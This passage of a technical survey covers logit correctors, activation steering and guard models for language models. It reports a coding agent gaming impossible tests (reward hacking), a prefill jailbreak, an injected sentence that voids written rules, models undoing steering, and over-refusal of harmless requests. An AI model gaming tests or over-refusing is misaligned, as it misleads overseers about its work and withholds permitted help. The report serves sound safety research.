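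This procedure also limits how much more likely the corrector can make any token. The system can choose a token only if at least one of the $n$ draws produced it, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times the token's chance in a single draw. With 10 candidates, no token can become more than 10 times as likely as under nucleus sampling alone, the same ratio that a logit cap of 1.15 would allow. The paper also describes a shortcut that uses ordinary softmax sampling. If the shortcut reweights every token in the nucleus, the corrector is still restricted to those tokens, but it can make one more than 10 times as likely.

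Adding aligners with 1 and 3 billion parameters to base models with 8 and 14 billion raised the rate at which AI judges preferred the answers by an average of 20 percent for instruction-following and 7 percent for summaries. The researchers had first fine-tuned the base models briefly so that they would end their answers properly, so the base models weren't quite in their original state.

### What the ideal correction depends on

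Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, work out what the best possible logit correction would be. Suppose an answer $y$ earns a reward $r(y)$, and each nat of KL divergence from the base model costs τ. The ideal amount to add to a candidate token's logit is

$$\log\ \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,r(y)/\tau}\big]$$

where the average runs over all the ways the base model might finish the answer after that token. Let a correct answer earn 1, a wrong one 0, and τ be 1. If the base model goes on to succeed 80 percent of the time after token A and 20 percent after token B, A's logit should rise by 0.57 more than B's.

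The same mathematics shows that a penalty would amount to a limit if rewards are bounded. If they lie between 0 and R, the ideal corrector makes no answer more than $e^{R/\tau}$ times as likely as before, however long the answer is. When R and τ both equal 1, the maximum increase is about 2.7 times. The corrections at different tokens are consistent with one another, so a large boost early in an answer leaves less to add later.

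A trained module only approximates these values, and its errors can add up. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) proves that, for two approximate methods whose value estimates lie between 0 and B, the KL divergence of a T-token answer is at most TB/β, where β has the same role as τ. Unlike the ideal corrector's bound, this one grows with the length of the answer.

The ideal correction also depends on the question and on everything written so far. To see how much a corrector could achieve without that information, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues added the same list of adjustments to the logits at every token. Llama 3.1 8B's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 30.3 to 33.1 percent. The adjustments favoured tidy formatting and clear endings, but they couldn't supply a missing reasoning step. Adjustments meant to shorten answers cut the average length from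 941 to 864 tokens, while LoRA fine-tuning cut it to 466.

Yang (2026), in *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, tried to use fixed adjustments to restore what models had lost when retrained. Across 14 pairs of original and retrained models, adjusting the 4,096 most common tokens recovered at most 9.8 percent of the lost ability to predict web text. Changing the temperature as well raised the best result to 36 percent, but models retrained on mathematics recovered about 1 percent. A better fitting method might recover more, but these results suggest that a corrector must read the context to repair most faults.

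### A corrector trained on the model's mistakes

Kishore's module, CRN v2, does read the context, through the base model's final activation $h$:

$$\hat\ell=\ell_{\text{base}}+g\,W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_{\text{down}}\,h)$$

$W_{\text{down}}$ compresses the 1,536 numbers in $h$ to 128, GELU is a smooth nonlinear function, and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands the result into one adjustment per token in the vocabulary. The number $g$ is a learned gate that starts near zero, so the corrected model at first behaves like the base model. After training, $g$ has the same value for every token of every answer, so it can't turn the correction on or off for particular tokens.

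Kishore trained the module on 83,400 pairs of right and wrong answers. The first stage trained it to imitate the right answers, with a penalty of 0.1 times the KL divergence between the base and corrected models. The second stage was a short round of preference training to make the right answer more likely relative to the base model's wrong one.

Training can still produce a large correction despite this penalty if the correction lowers the imitation loss by more than it adds to the penalty. Suppose the base model gives the token in the training answer a 1 percent chance and the corrector raises that to 90 percent. The imitation loss falls by 4.5, while the penalty adds only 0.22, so training pushes the corrector toward the change. This is desirable if the training answer is right, but the penalty is no larger if the answer is wrong or harmful.

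The penalty also averages the log ratio under the base model, so it only lightly penalises the corrector for making rare tokens likely. If the corrector raises a one-in-a-million token to 10 percent, the divergence is 0.11 nats by Kishore's measure, but it would be 1.06 nats if the average were taken under the corrected model. The penalty mostly discourages the corrector from suppressing tokens that are likely under the base model.

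The table gives the number of correct answers. BoolQ tests reading comprehension with yes-or-no questions, and car-wash is a small set of reasoning questions.

| Test | Questions | Base model | With CRN v2 | With LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | 60 | 7 | 32 | 50 |
| Reworded exam | 120 | not measured | 52 | 93 |
| MMLU | 200 | 125 | 125 | 64 |
| BoolQ | 200 | 144 | 144 | 110 |
| Car-wash | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

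LoRA fixed more errors, but its MMLU score fell by 30.5 percentage points and its BoolQ score by 17. CRN v2 left both unchanged.

The exam is weak evidence that the module can correct errors it hasn't seen, because every question appeared word for word in the training data. CRN v2's score fell from 53 to 43 percent on a reworded version that mostly added phrases such as "Can you answer:". Kishore describes the 32 correct answers as fixing 53.3 percent of the base model's errors, but the base model had already answered 7 questions correctly. The net gain was 25 answers out of 53 errors, or 47 percent.

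It's also unclear what protected the other scores. Freezing the base model can't fully explain it, because LoRA also leaves the original weights frozen, as the paper acknowledges. The KL penalty may also have helped. When Kishore cut its weight to a tenth, the exam score dropped to 21 out of 60, but the same experiment doubled the module's internal width and quadrupled the preference training, so any of the three changes could have caused the drop. MMLU stayed at 62.5 percent throughout, which suggests that the penalty's exact weight had little effect on that score.

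A simpler possibility is that the corrections on these questions were too small to change the answers. Kishore's system always takes the top-scoring token, so the tests would have missed any shift in probability that didn't change the base model's first choice. Also, 200 questions are too few to rule out a loss of a few points.

### Why an earlier correction can do more damage

Kishore's smaller module, which has 1.6 million parameters and corrects the activations at the seventh layer, answered 30 of the 60 exam questions correctly after imitation training alone. On the reworded exam it got 67 out of 120, better than CRN v2's 52. In the unlogged run that ended with 13 percent on MMLU, preference training left the exam score unchanged, but the model gave the same answer to every BoolQ question.

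Random guessing on MMLU's four-choice questions would score about 25 percent. The model scored lower, so it had probably often stopped giving valid answers. This single run shows that such a collapse may be possible, but it does not measure how common it is.

An early correction could do this because the later layers may enlarge it. If each of 27 layers enlarged a disturbance by 10 percent, it would end up 13 times as large.

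An early correction also lasts longer. When a language model generates a token, its layers use the activations they computed for earlier tokens. A logit correction can influence the rest of the answer only by changing which token the system generates, whereas a correction at layer 7 changes stored activations that the model reuses for later tokens, even if the words stay the same.

But corrections aren't always more useful when more layers follow the module. A module at layer 4 got only 18 exam questions right, again in a single run.

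### Raising the strength

Strengthening a correction that is always on can ruin ordinary answers. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CARE* with contrastive decoding, which subtracts an unwanted model's logits from the main model's. The main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the unwanted one was an uncensored version of it, instructed to be unsafe. As the strength rose from 0 to 1, the rate of harmful responses fell from 12.28 to 6.55 percent. But for responses that had needed no correction, the quality score, based on comparisons with GPT-4o's answers, fell from 64.5 to almost zero.

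The formula probably explains much of this collapse. Suppose both models give a sensible word a logit of 10, while the main model gives a nonsense word −5 and the uncensored one gives it −6. At a strength of 1, the sensible word gets 0 and the nonsense word gets 1, so the nonsense word becomes more likely. Proxy-tuning avoids this because it keeps the large model's logits and only adds a difference to them.

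Another always-on method in the same study uses a guard model's scores to choose tokens. It still had a quality score of 53.12 at its highest strength, but it was less effective at preventing harm, with a harmful response rate of 11.59 percent.

### Correcting only when something seems wrong

CARE applies the correction only after a guard model detects harm. The system withholds the latest 40 tokens from the user, and the guard model checks the text every 20 tokens. If the text looks unsafe, the system deletes the withheld tokens and generates them again with the correction on. It tries at most five times, so it generates no more than 200 tokens with the correction on.

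With this trigger, full-strength contrastive decoding produced harmful responses 4.57 percent of the time and had a quality score of 49.63. Without it, the figures were 6.55 percent and 0.01. The best version dropped the logit correction and had the model write a short criticism of its own answer before continuing. This lowered the harmful rate to 4.53 percent and raised the quality score to 55.95. Much of the benefit therefore comes from choosing when to intervene.

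Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, use disagreement between two models to decide when to correct a token. A small safety-trained model runs alongside the base model, and at each token the system measures how far apart their probabilities are on a scale from 0 to 1. It adds this distance to a running total that decays slightly at every step. When the total reaches a threshold, the system corrects the current token and resets the total.

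If the running total of disagreement halves before each new token's disagreement is added, and the threshold is 1, a steady disagreement of 0.3 never triggers a correction, because the total levels off at 0.6. A steady disagreement of 0.6 triggers one at the third token. Sustained disagreement can trigger a correction even when the cause isn't danger. For example, a small model may disagree about a mathematics problem because it's worse at mathematics.

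Shen and colleagues reduce this risk by having the base model rate how risky each prompt is before answering. The system then averages the two models' probabilities, giving the safety model a weight of 0.9 for risky prompts and 0.1 for the rest, and always picks the most likely token. At a weight of 0.1, the safety model can change the choice only if the base model's top token leads the next by less than about 11 percentage points. At 0.9, it can change any choice.

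On school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.5 percent without a defence, 78.8 percent with the trigger, and 68.7 percent with SafeDecoding, an older method that applies the same kind of correction throughout. Another test used Vicuna, a model with weak safety training, and an attack in which the attacker writes the first ten tokens of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The attack succeeded 67 percent of the time against the undefended model, 66 percent against SafeDecoding, and 5 percent against the triggered system.

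Llama did worse with the triggered system, however, on XSTest, which measures how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones that sound similar. Its error rate was 21.8 percent with the triggered system, compared with 15.6 percent without a defence and 14.9 percent with SafeDecoding. When Shen and colleagues fixed the safety model's weight in advance for all prompts, no value gave both high safety and high usefulness.

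### Borrowing refusals from another model family

Models fine-tuned for medicine, finance or mathematics often lose some of their readiness to refuse. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) built AlignBeam to restore it using a small, safe model from a different family. At each of the first few tokens, the system turns the safe model's 50 most likely tokens into text and looks up the matching tokens in the fine-tuned model's vocabulary. It averages the two models' probabilities for those tokens, usually with equal weight. The fine-tuned model then completes three candidate answers alone, and a small judge model picks the safest.

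The correction usually covers only six tokens, but the safe model has great authority over them. Even if the safe model's weight in the average were zero, the specialist could choose only from the safe model's 50 candidate tokens. The Residual Alignment Model reverses this arrangement by having the base model supply the candidates.

Across five models, three of them specialists, the average refusal rate rose from 38.1 to 91.5 percent on AdvBench and from 25.9 to 76.4 percent on HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests. These rates are based on stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they understate how safe the uncorrected models were, some of which produced harmless gibberish. The share of safe answers rose from 66.5 to 97.2 percent on AdvBench and from 54.2 to 89.2 percent on HarmBench, according to the benchmarks' own judge model. Accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points on tests of mathematics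 and medicine, though the researchers ran those tests with one candidate answer instead of three.

The safe model's excessive caution carried over too. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on XSTest's harmless requests rose from 5.6 to 40 percent. The short correction was also not always enough. The mathematics model would begin with a refusal and then comply, so it needed 20 corrected tokens instead of six. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts can draw out harm later in the answer, the average refusal rate rose only from 19.5 to 21 percent.

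Starting every answer with a fixed opening is much simpler than AlignBeam and worked almost as well. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.7 percent of AdvBench requests with the fixed opening and 94.4 percent with AlignBeam. It also refused 29 percent of the harmless requests in another set with the fixed opening, compared with 26 percent with AlignBeam. For blatant requests, the exact probabilities may matter less than getting the first few words right.

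### Penalties, tuned strengths and enforced limits

A penalty influences what a corrector learns, and a tuned strength scales the learned correction, but neither guarantees that the next correction will be small. *RIVO* (Li, Huang and Yu, 2026) shows how much can depend on the tuning. Its corrector serves an AI agent that searches documents to answer hard questions. When the search seems to be failing, the corrector changes up to 128 logits at each token of a hint about where to look next. Li and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on the outcome of the whole search.

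They then varied the strength from −20 to 20 on questions that had triggered a correction. The best value was −10, which raised the success rate from 16 to 24 percent. A negative strength subtracts the module's output instead of adding it. The sign may only reflect a choice made in training, but designers still have to find the right setting by testing.

Li and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently small correction helps if it points towards tokens that lead to better results. How small it must be depends on how quickly the benefit changes with the correction's strength. They didn't estimate this, so the theorem doesn't give a usable cap. In the full test, removing the logit correction lowered the success rate from 59.3 to 56.8 percent. Removing the learned part of the trigger lowered it to 53.6 percent, so here too the timing of the correction mattered more than its content.

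| Method | Enforced while the system runs | Only penalised or tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy-tuning | – | Strength |
| Residual Alignment Model | Choice limited to the base model's candidates | – |
| CRN v2 | – | KL penalty during training |
| CARE with contrastive decoding | Guard trigger, at most 200 corrected tokens | Strength |
| Single-neuron gating | Disagreement trigger, weight of 0.1 or 0.9 | Threshold |
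| AlignBeam | First 6 or 20 tokens only | Weight of the safe model |
| RIVO | Trigger, at most 128 logits per token | Strength |
| Anchored Decoding | KL budget | – |

Only Anchored Decoding, the method of He and colleagues, explicitly caps how far the probabilities can move. Even an enforced cap can be too loose to affect the output. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) measured how often the cap changed the output. A cap of 0.1 nats per token changed it at 95 percent of steps. At 20 nats, the loosest setting He and colleagues tested, the system always served the large model's text unchanged.

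The same paper proves that a corrector with a fixed total budget must be selective. For example, a budget of 2.5 nats allows an average of at most 25 corrections larger than 0.1 nats per answer, whether answers have 100 tokens or 10,000. In a long answer, the corrector can therefore make strong corrections at a few well-chosen tokens, but not at every token.

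## Steering a model's internal activations within limits

A corrector can steer the activations that lead to the logits instead of adjusting the logits directly. Such a corrector is often just a direction and a rule for how far to move the activations along it, so it is easy to limit. However, limiting the activations does not by itself limit the model's behaviour.

### How to find a direction

Researchers usually compute a steering vector by comparing two sets of examples. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, collected 500 texts that displayed a trait, such as joy, and 500 that displayed its opposite or no particular trait. They ran the texts through the model, recorded the activations at one layer, averaged them for each set and subtracted the second average from the first. If the activations average (6, 2, 1) for the joyful texts and (2,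 2, 1) for the others, the steering vector is (4, 0, 0).

This difference includes everything that separates the two sets, so the choice of examples matters. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction for reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Their coding agent sometimes made its programs pass the tests without solving the task. They collected sentences in which it planned such a hack and sentences in which it declined to. Both kinds tend to come just before the agent acts, so comparing either kind with the rest of the agent's reasoning partly picks up "about to act". Subtracting the "decline" direction from the "hack" direction removes what they share. However, an agent that declines to hack is also more likely to finish and submit its work, so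 steering away from hacking still pushes the agent somewhat towards finishing.

A direction can also come from optimisation. Meek and colleagues froze the model and trained only a direction, which they initialised at random. They used 108 sentences in which the agent committed to a hack, and paired each with six honest alternatives, such as a resolution to submit its best attempt. Training made the honest sentences more likely and the hacking ones less likely. Once a sentence reached a set target, training stopped optimising it, since going further can make the model incoherent.

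The optimised directions were harder to inspect than the averaged one. The researchers used an interpretability tool to translate each direction into the tokens it promotes. The averaged direction gave "trick" and "disguised", while the optimised ones gave mostly punctuation, numerals and unrelated fragments. A designer who uses an optimised direction therefore has to run tests to find out what else it does.

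### Adding, capping and flooring

Let $v$ be a direction of length one. The projection $p = v^\top h$ measures how far the activation $h$ extends along it. Steering can change the projection in three ways:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{add:}\quad & h \leftarrow h + s\,v\\
\text{cap:}\quad & h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\ p-\tau)\,v\\
\text{floor:}\quad & h \leftarrow h + \max(0,\ \tau-p)\,v
\end{aligned}
$$

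Addition moves every activation by the same amount $s$ along $v$. A cap lowers an activation's projection onto $v$ to $τ$ if it is above $τ$, and a floor raises it to $τ$ if it is below. All three operations leave the part of the activation perpendicular to $v$ unchanged.

| Operation | A projection of 3 becomes | A projection of 9 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Add −4 | −1 | 5 |
| Cap at 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Floor at 5 | 5 | 9 |

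Steering with a cap of 5 lowers a projection of 9 to 5 and leaves a projection of 3 unchanged. Adding −4 to every projection also lowers the 9 to 5, but it lowers the 3 to −1, even though the 3 may have needed no correction.

Adding a fixed vector to a model's activations shifts them by the same amount in the same direction every time, whether or not they need correcting. A cap acts only when the activation's projection onto a fixed direction exceeds a threshold, but it doesn't limit the size of the correction, so a cap of 5 cuts a projection of 50 by 45. A designer could limit the cut to 2, but the projection would then fall only to 48, and the most extreme activations are probably the ones that most need correcting.

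A cap can also lower the projection but never raise it, so a cap on a hacking direction can't push the activation further towards hacking, even with a badly chosen threshold. This protection depends on having the right direction, because if someone had swapped the labels on the examples, the cap would suppress honesty just as reliably.

Meek and colleagues chose capping partly because the highest projection among the latest tokens predicted a hack better than the average projection did, which suggests that hacks follow brief spikes. A cap cuts off the spikes and leaves the rest of the reasoning unchanged.

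### Keeping a model in character

A language model can play many characters, and its developers train it to play a helpful assistant by default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that measures how fully it is in this character. They had three models play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, and answer the same 240 questions in each role under five instructions. An AI judge discarded answers that didn't take on the role. The researchers calculated the direction at every layer by subtracting the average activation for the fully played roles from the average for the default assistant.

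In simulations of ordinary conversations, requests for help with code or writing kept models near the assistant end of this axis, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away. In a test on one model, Qwen 3 32B, the further it was from the assistant end, the more likely it was to answer a harmful question on the next turn. The correlation was only moderate because the answers also depended on which other character the model was playing. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

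Lu and colleagues call their correction "activation capping", but it is a floor in this report's terms because it sets a minimum projection. To choose the minimum, they compared four percentiles of the projections from 912,000 responses, some in the default character and some in other roles. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. It was also close to the assistant's average projection, so the floor probably changes many ordinary activations, though by small amounts.

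The floor had a useful effect only when it acted on several neighbouring layers at once. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. A change made in these late layers has less room to grow than one made at layer 7, where Kishore placed the module whose knowledge score collapsed.

The main test used 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. The floor cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60 percent. Lu and colleagues found no overall loss on four tests of ability, and some scores rose slightly. The tests were IFEval for following instructions, MMLU Pro for general knowledge, GSM8K for school mathematics and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence.

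Without correction, however, the three models gave harmful responses to 65 to 88 percent of these prompts, compared with at most 4.5 percent when the same questions were asked without a character for the model to play. A 60 percent reduction still leaves a harmful response rate of about 26 to 35 percent.

The researchers also chose the layers and the threshold using results from these same prompts and tests, so the figures may somewhat overstate how well the method works. They did check the chosen settings on a few long conversations. In one, Llama without the floor gradually began to encourage a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. With the floor on, it treated the same messages as signs of serious distress and suggested that the user seek contact with other people.

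The two models were not frontier models and answered without a separate reasoning stage. The floor also keeps a model close to its default character, so any faults in that character remain.

### Steering a coding agent away from cheating

Meek and colleagues tested their directions on Qwen3.5-27B with tasks from ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems whose tests contain deliberate contradictions. A program can pass these tests only by cheating, for example by recognising the test inputs and returning whatever answer each test expects. The researchers also measured the agent's ability on the original problems with correct tests.

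They steered every reasoning token at layer 35. Each setting had 60 runs, two for each of 30 tasks, and a single run could last 120 turns and take three or four hours. The table gives results in percent. (Projections can be negative, so a cap of −8 is tighter than a cap of 0.)

| Setting | Hacked the impossible tests | Submitted honest work | Solved the original problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27 | 60 | 75 |
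| Averaged direction, cap of 0 | 10 | 67 | 75 |
| Averaged direction, cap of −8 | 3 | 72 | 77 |
| Averaged direction, cap of −16 | 0 | 85 | 73 |
| Averaged direction, adding −6 | 0 | 78 | 77 |
| Optimised direction, cap of −12 | 0 | 75 | 65 |
| Optimised direction, adding 16 | 0 | 92 | 82 |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2 | 78 | 77 |

The model still hacked a good deal under a loose cap, but tighter caps cut hacking to 3 percent or less. Adding an optimised vector eliminated hacking in these runs and gave the highest solve rate of the settings shown. However, 60 runs are too few to establish that steering works better than the written rules, since 2 percent is a single run. Zero hacks in 60 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 4 percent, and the rise in the solve rate from 75 to 82 percent could easily be chance.

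The written rules, a list of principles such as never writing special code for the test inputs, are far easier to use than steering. But Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are fragile. When they added one sentence to the task telling the agent to disregard any rule that stopped it passing the tests, most of the rules' benefit disappeared. They tried this sentence only against the written rules, so the experiment doesn't show that steering would have resisted it better.

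Another experiment steered the agent towards the activations that appeared when it cited the rules. Setting a floor on this direction worked less well than capping the hacking direction. With the floor at its strongest setting, the agent still hacked in 10 percent of runs.

To see whether the directions worked outside programming, the researchers took 400 written tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, a dataset of tasks that a model can game. Activations were distributed differently on these tasks, so they used 91 to choose new strengths and thresholds and tested on the other 309. Without steering, the model hacked 42 percent of the time and gave unusable answers 4 percent of the time. Subtracting the averaged direction lowered hacking to 28 percent and unusable answers to 1 percent. Adding the optimised vector from the coding tasks lowered hacking to 23 percent but raised unusable answers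 to 11 percent. A new vector, trained on the same hacking sentences but with honest alternatives better suited to written tasks, lowered hacking to 6 percent, also with 11 percent unusable answers.

The effect carried over only after the researchers reset the steering strength, and the strongest settings replaced some of the cheating with broken answers.

In a further test, the model wrote short stories in which someone faces an awkward question, such as whether a stereo was already broken before it was posted to the manufacturer. Reversing the sign of the same direction, so that it steered towards hacking, doubled the share of stereo stories in which the owner lied, from 45 to 90 percent. Steering away from hacking reduced lying only modestly across six such stories. A correction with the wrong sign could therefore do harm well beyond the task that the direction came from.

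The study covers one model and one main set of coding tasks, and its averaged direction came from just 24 recorded runs. Another AI model supplied the labels for hacking and declining. The researchers steered along one direction at a time, although hacking may involve several.

### Why too much steering damages a model

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, adding a small vector to the activations raises the average prediction error in proportion to the square of the vector's strength. Doubling a small strength therefore roughly quadruples the increase in error. In real language models, the error followed the same U-shaped curve around zero strength. The result concerns the average over all text, so steering can still improve a model on the particular inputs where it needs correcting.

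At very large steering strengths, the prompt stops affecting the model's output. Language models rescale their activations to a standard length before most steps. Suppose an activation is (3, 4), the steering direction is (1, 0), and the second number carries the prompt's content. Rescaling the activation to length one gives (0.6, 0.8). If steering adds 100 to the first number before rescaling, the result is about (0.999, 0.04), and the prompt's content has almost vanished. As the strength grows without limit, the output becomes the same for every prompt.

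Between these extremes, increasing the steering strength first raises the probability of most words related to the target concept, then lowers it as a few words take up most of the probability. The best strength is therefore somewhere in the middle, and it varies with the prompt.

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the damage at intermediate strengths. It separates a model's preference for a concept from its ability to produce any sensible answer. If the task is to review a restaurant, preference is whether the review is positive, and ability is whether the text is a readable restaurant review. Preference rose almost in a straight line with steering strength, then flattened out, while ability was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions. Fine-tuning the weights directly or with LoRA gave similar curves when the researchers scaled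 the changes up and down.

One proposed explanation is that a model's activations normally stay in or near a limited region, and the later layers have learned to process only activations from that region. A small push would change the concept while keeping the activations close to the region, but a large one would move them outside it and make the later layers' results unreliable. Curves based on this idea matched the measurements closely, mostly with an R² above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. But the preference curve has nine adjustable numbers, enough to fit many smooth curves, so the close match is only weak evidence for the explanation.

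Steering can also disturb concepts that nobody meant to change. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, moving an activation by 10 along one also moves it by 3 along the other. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, estimated the total side effects for a 14-billion-parameter model. On each of six benchmarks, accuracy was lower when the side effects were larger, with correlations stronger than −0.9.

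### When preserving the length makes things worse

Adding a vector to an activation usually changes both its direction and its length. Some designers therefore rotate the activation instead, which keeps its length unchanged. The reasoning behind this restriction is partly right. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in the activations of seven models. The classifiers did about as well with only the direction as with the full activation, but little better than chance with only the length.

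But when the rotation was large, keeping the activations' length fixed damaged the models' general use of language. Aparin and Gaintseva measured this by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. At their strongest setting, letting the length grow by 20 percent reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while results on the steered concept changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

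They suspect that a fixed length leaves too little room for everything else the activation has to represent. Suppose an activation has length 10 and starts at right angles to the target direction. The strongest setting requires a cosine similarity of 0.7, so 7 units must point along the target, and the part at right angles shrinks from 10 to about 7.1. If the length may grow to 12, that part is about 8.6 at the same cosine similarity.

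A limit on one property of an activation can thus increase the damage to the model. The experiments covered only one layer in each model and four length settings, so 20 percent is not a general recommendation. But a designer who wants to limit damage should measure it rather than assume that a fixed length will prevent it.

### How much steering a model can tolerate

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how much steering can change a model's behaviour within a fixed loss of ability. The study covered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Steering each behaviour up and down gave 56 cases. For each case, Raj found the layer where adding a vector had the most effect, then the strength that changed the behaviour most without exceeding a permitted loss on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. A strength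 qualified only if a pessimistic estimate of the loss stayed within the limit.

Raj then fixed the settings and tested them on new questions. A setting passed if it still changed the behaviour as intended and kept the pessimistic estimate of the loss within the limit.

| Permitted loss | Cases with any usable steering | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
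| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

Under the strictest limit, steering still changed the behaviour in 23 of the 24 cases. In nearly all the failures, steering exceeded the limit on lost ability, though it had appeared to meet that limit on the questions used to choose its strength. Raj points out that some of these failures may reflect statistical uncertainty rather than real damage, since a one-point loss is hard to rule out with about 1,500 questions per test. They are still a good reason to repeat the Assistant Axis tests on new prompts and questions.

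Limiting losses on three protected abilities did not prevent losses on others. With a permitted loss of 3 points on the protected tests, accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by an average of 10.24 points, and perplexity rose by 6.63 percent. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, but the average fall was more than three times the limit for the protected tests.

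The behavioural results were also less reliable when models wrote full answers instead of choosing between two options. Another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 4. Steering moved the sycophancy score in the intended direction, from 2.29 down to 1.35 or up to 2.77. The hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether the vector was meant to increase or reduce hallucination. A correction that works on a multiple-choice test can therefore make the behaviour slightly worse in ordinary use.

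### When the model undoes the correction

A base model does not always continue from wherever a corrector moves it, although all these methods assume that it will. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and academic topics while steering them towards an unrelated subject. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain how to calculate probabilities while being steered towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, but then, with the steering still on, it wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a mostly relevant explanation.

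The researchers call this endogenous steering resistance. They counted a case only if the model explicitly restarted its answer and the last attempt was better than the first, so they missed any recovery without a restart. Llama 3.3 70B did this in 3.8 percent of 4,877 steered answers, while four smaller models each did so in less than 1 percent. The study can't separate the effect of size from differences in design and training.

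In a control without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart, so the steering caused the restarts. Vectors made from contrasting Wikipedia texts produced about the same rate of recovery as the original vectors, which came from a tool that splits activations into separate features.

To test whether the model had to detect the steering to correct itself, McKenzie and colleagues copied the off-topic openings into new answers and let the model continue without steering. It corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent under steering. About 95 percent of these corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. The off-topic text was therefore enough to trigger self-correction, and the model didn't need to detect the steering.

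The model's reading of its own text doesn't fully explain how it stayed on topic after recovering. In 447 cases where the model recovered, the text after the restart scored 54.5 for relevance. When the researchers instead gave the steered model an equally long on-topic opening, its continuation scored 30.4, compared with 8.7 with no opening. On-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction may explain the rest, or internal processes may help counteract the steering. Switching off 26 internal features associated with self-correction lowered the recovery rate from 3.8 to 2.8 percent, while switching off comparable random features did not.

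A similar reaction could weaken a safety corrector. If steering made a model begin a refusal that didn't seem to fit the request, the model might restart and give the harmful answer. McKenzie and colleagues warn that resistance could interfere with useful steering as well as with attacks, because the model can't tell the two apart. But they tested only steering towards irrelevant subjects, by adding a vector at one layer. Their experiments don't show how often a model would undo a safety correction, or whether it would resist a cap as it resists an added vector.

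A robot's base policy that steers back on course can likewise cancel useful corrections along with harmful ones.

Prompts can strengthen a model's resistance to steering. When the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, the share of answers in which it restarted rose from 7.4 to 31.7 percent, and the share in which it successfully recovered rose from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. A steering strength set under one prompt may therefore have less effect under another.

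Steering harder is a poor way to keep a model from returning to its earlier behavior. Models recovered from steering most often at moderate strengths and less often at high ones, but only because their answers broke down into repetition. Designers have to test a steering corrector on complete answers from the model they plan to use, because a correction that works in the opening sentences may not last to the end.

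## Guard models and modules that rewrite answers

A guard model checks the base model's text and decides whether the user receives it. Many guards also check the user's request. A steered model can undo a correction by restarting its answer, but it can't undo a guard's block. Other modules rewrite the text. How much harm any of these could do after bad training depends largely on what it is allowed to output.

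### From a flag to a new answer

The table groups these correctors by what they output. The right-hand column gives the largest factor by which a badly trained corrector could multiply the base model's probability of giving any particular answer.

| The corrector may output | Largest possible multiple |
|---|---|
| A flag for someone else to act on | 1 |
| A block, after which the user gets a fixed refusal | 1 (except for the refusal itself) |
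| A block, after which the base model tries again | 1/a, where a is the share of answers the guard accepts |
| A choice among n answers from the base model | n |
| A rewritten sentence | No limit |
| A new answer | No limit |

A corrector that only flags errors has no effect unless someone acts on the flags. In *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024) built a corrector that approves or rejects each label from an image classifier. The rejected images can then go to a human expert or another model.

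A guard that replaces every blocked answer with a fixed refusal can make only that refusal more likely. Suppose the base model gives answer $y$ with probability $p(y)$, and let $g(y)$ be 1 if the guard accepts $y$ and 0 if it blocks it. The user then receives any answer $y$ other than the refusal with probability $p(y)\,g(y)$, which is never more than $p(y)$.

The system can instead ask the base model for another answer each time the guard blocks one. Let $a$ be the share of the base model's answers to this request that the guard accepts. The user receives $y$ if the base model gives it on the first try, or on the second try after one rejection, and so on:

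$$q(y)=p(y)\,g(y)\,\big[1+(1-a)+(1-a)^2+\dots\big]=\frac{p(y)\,g(y)}{a}$$

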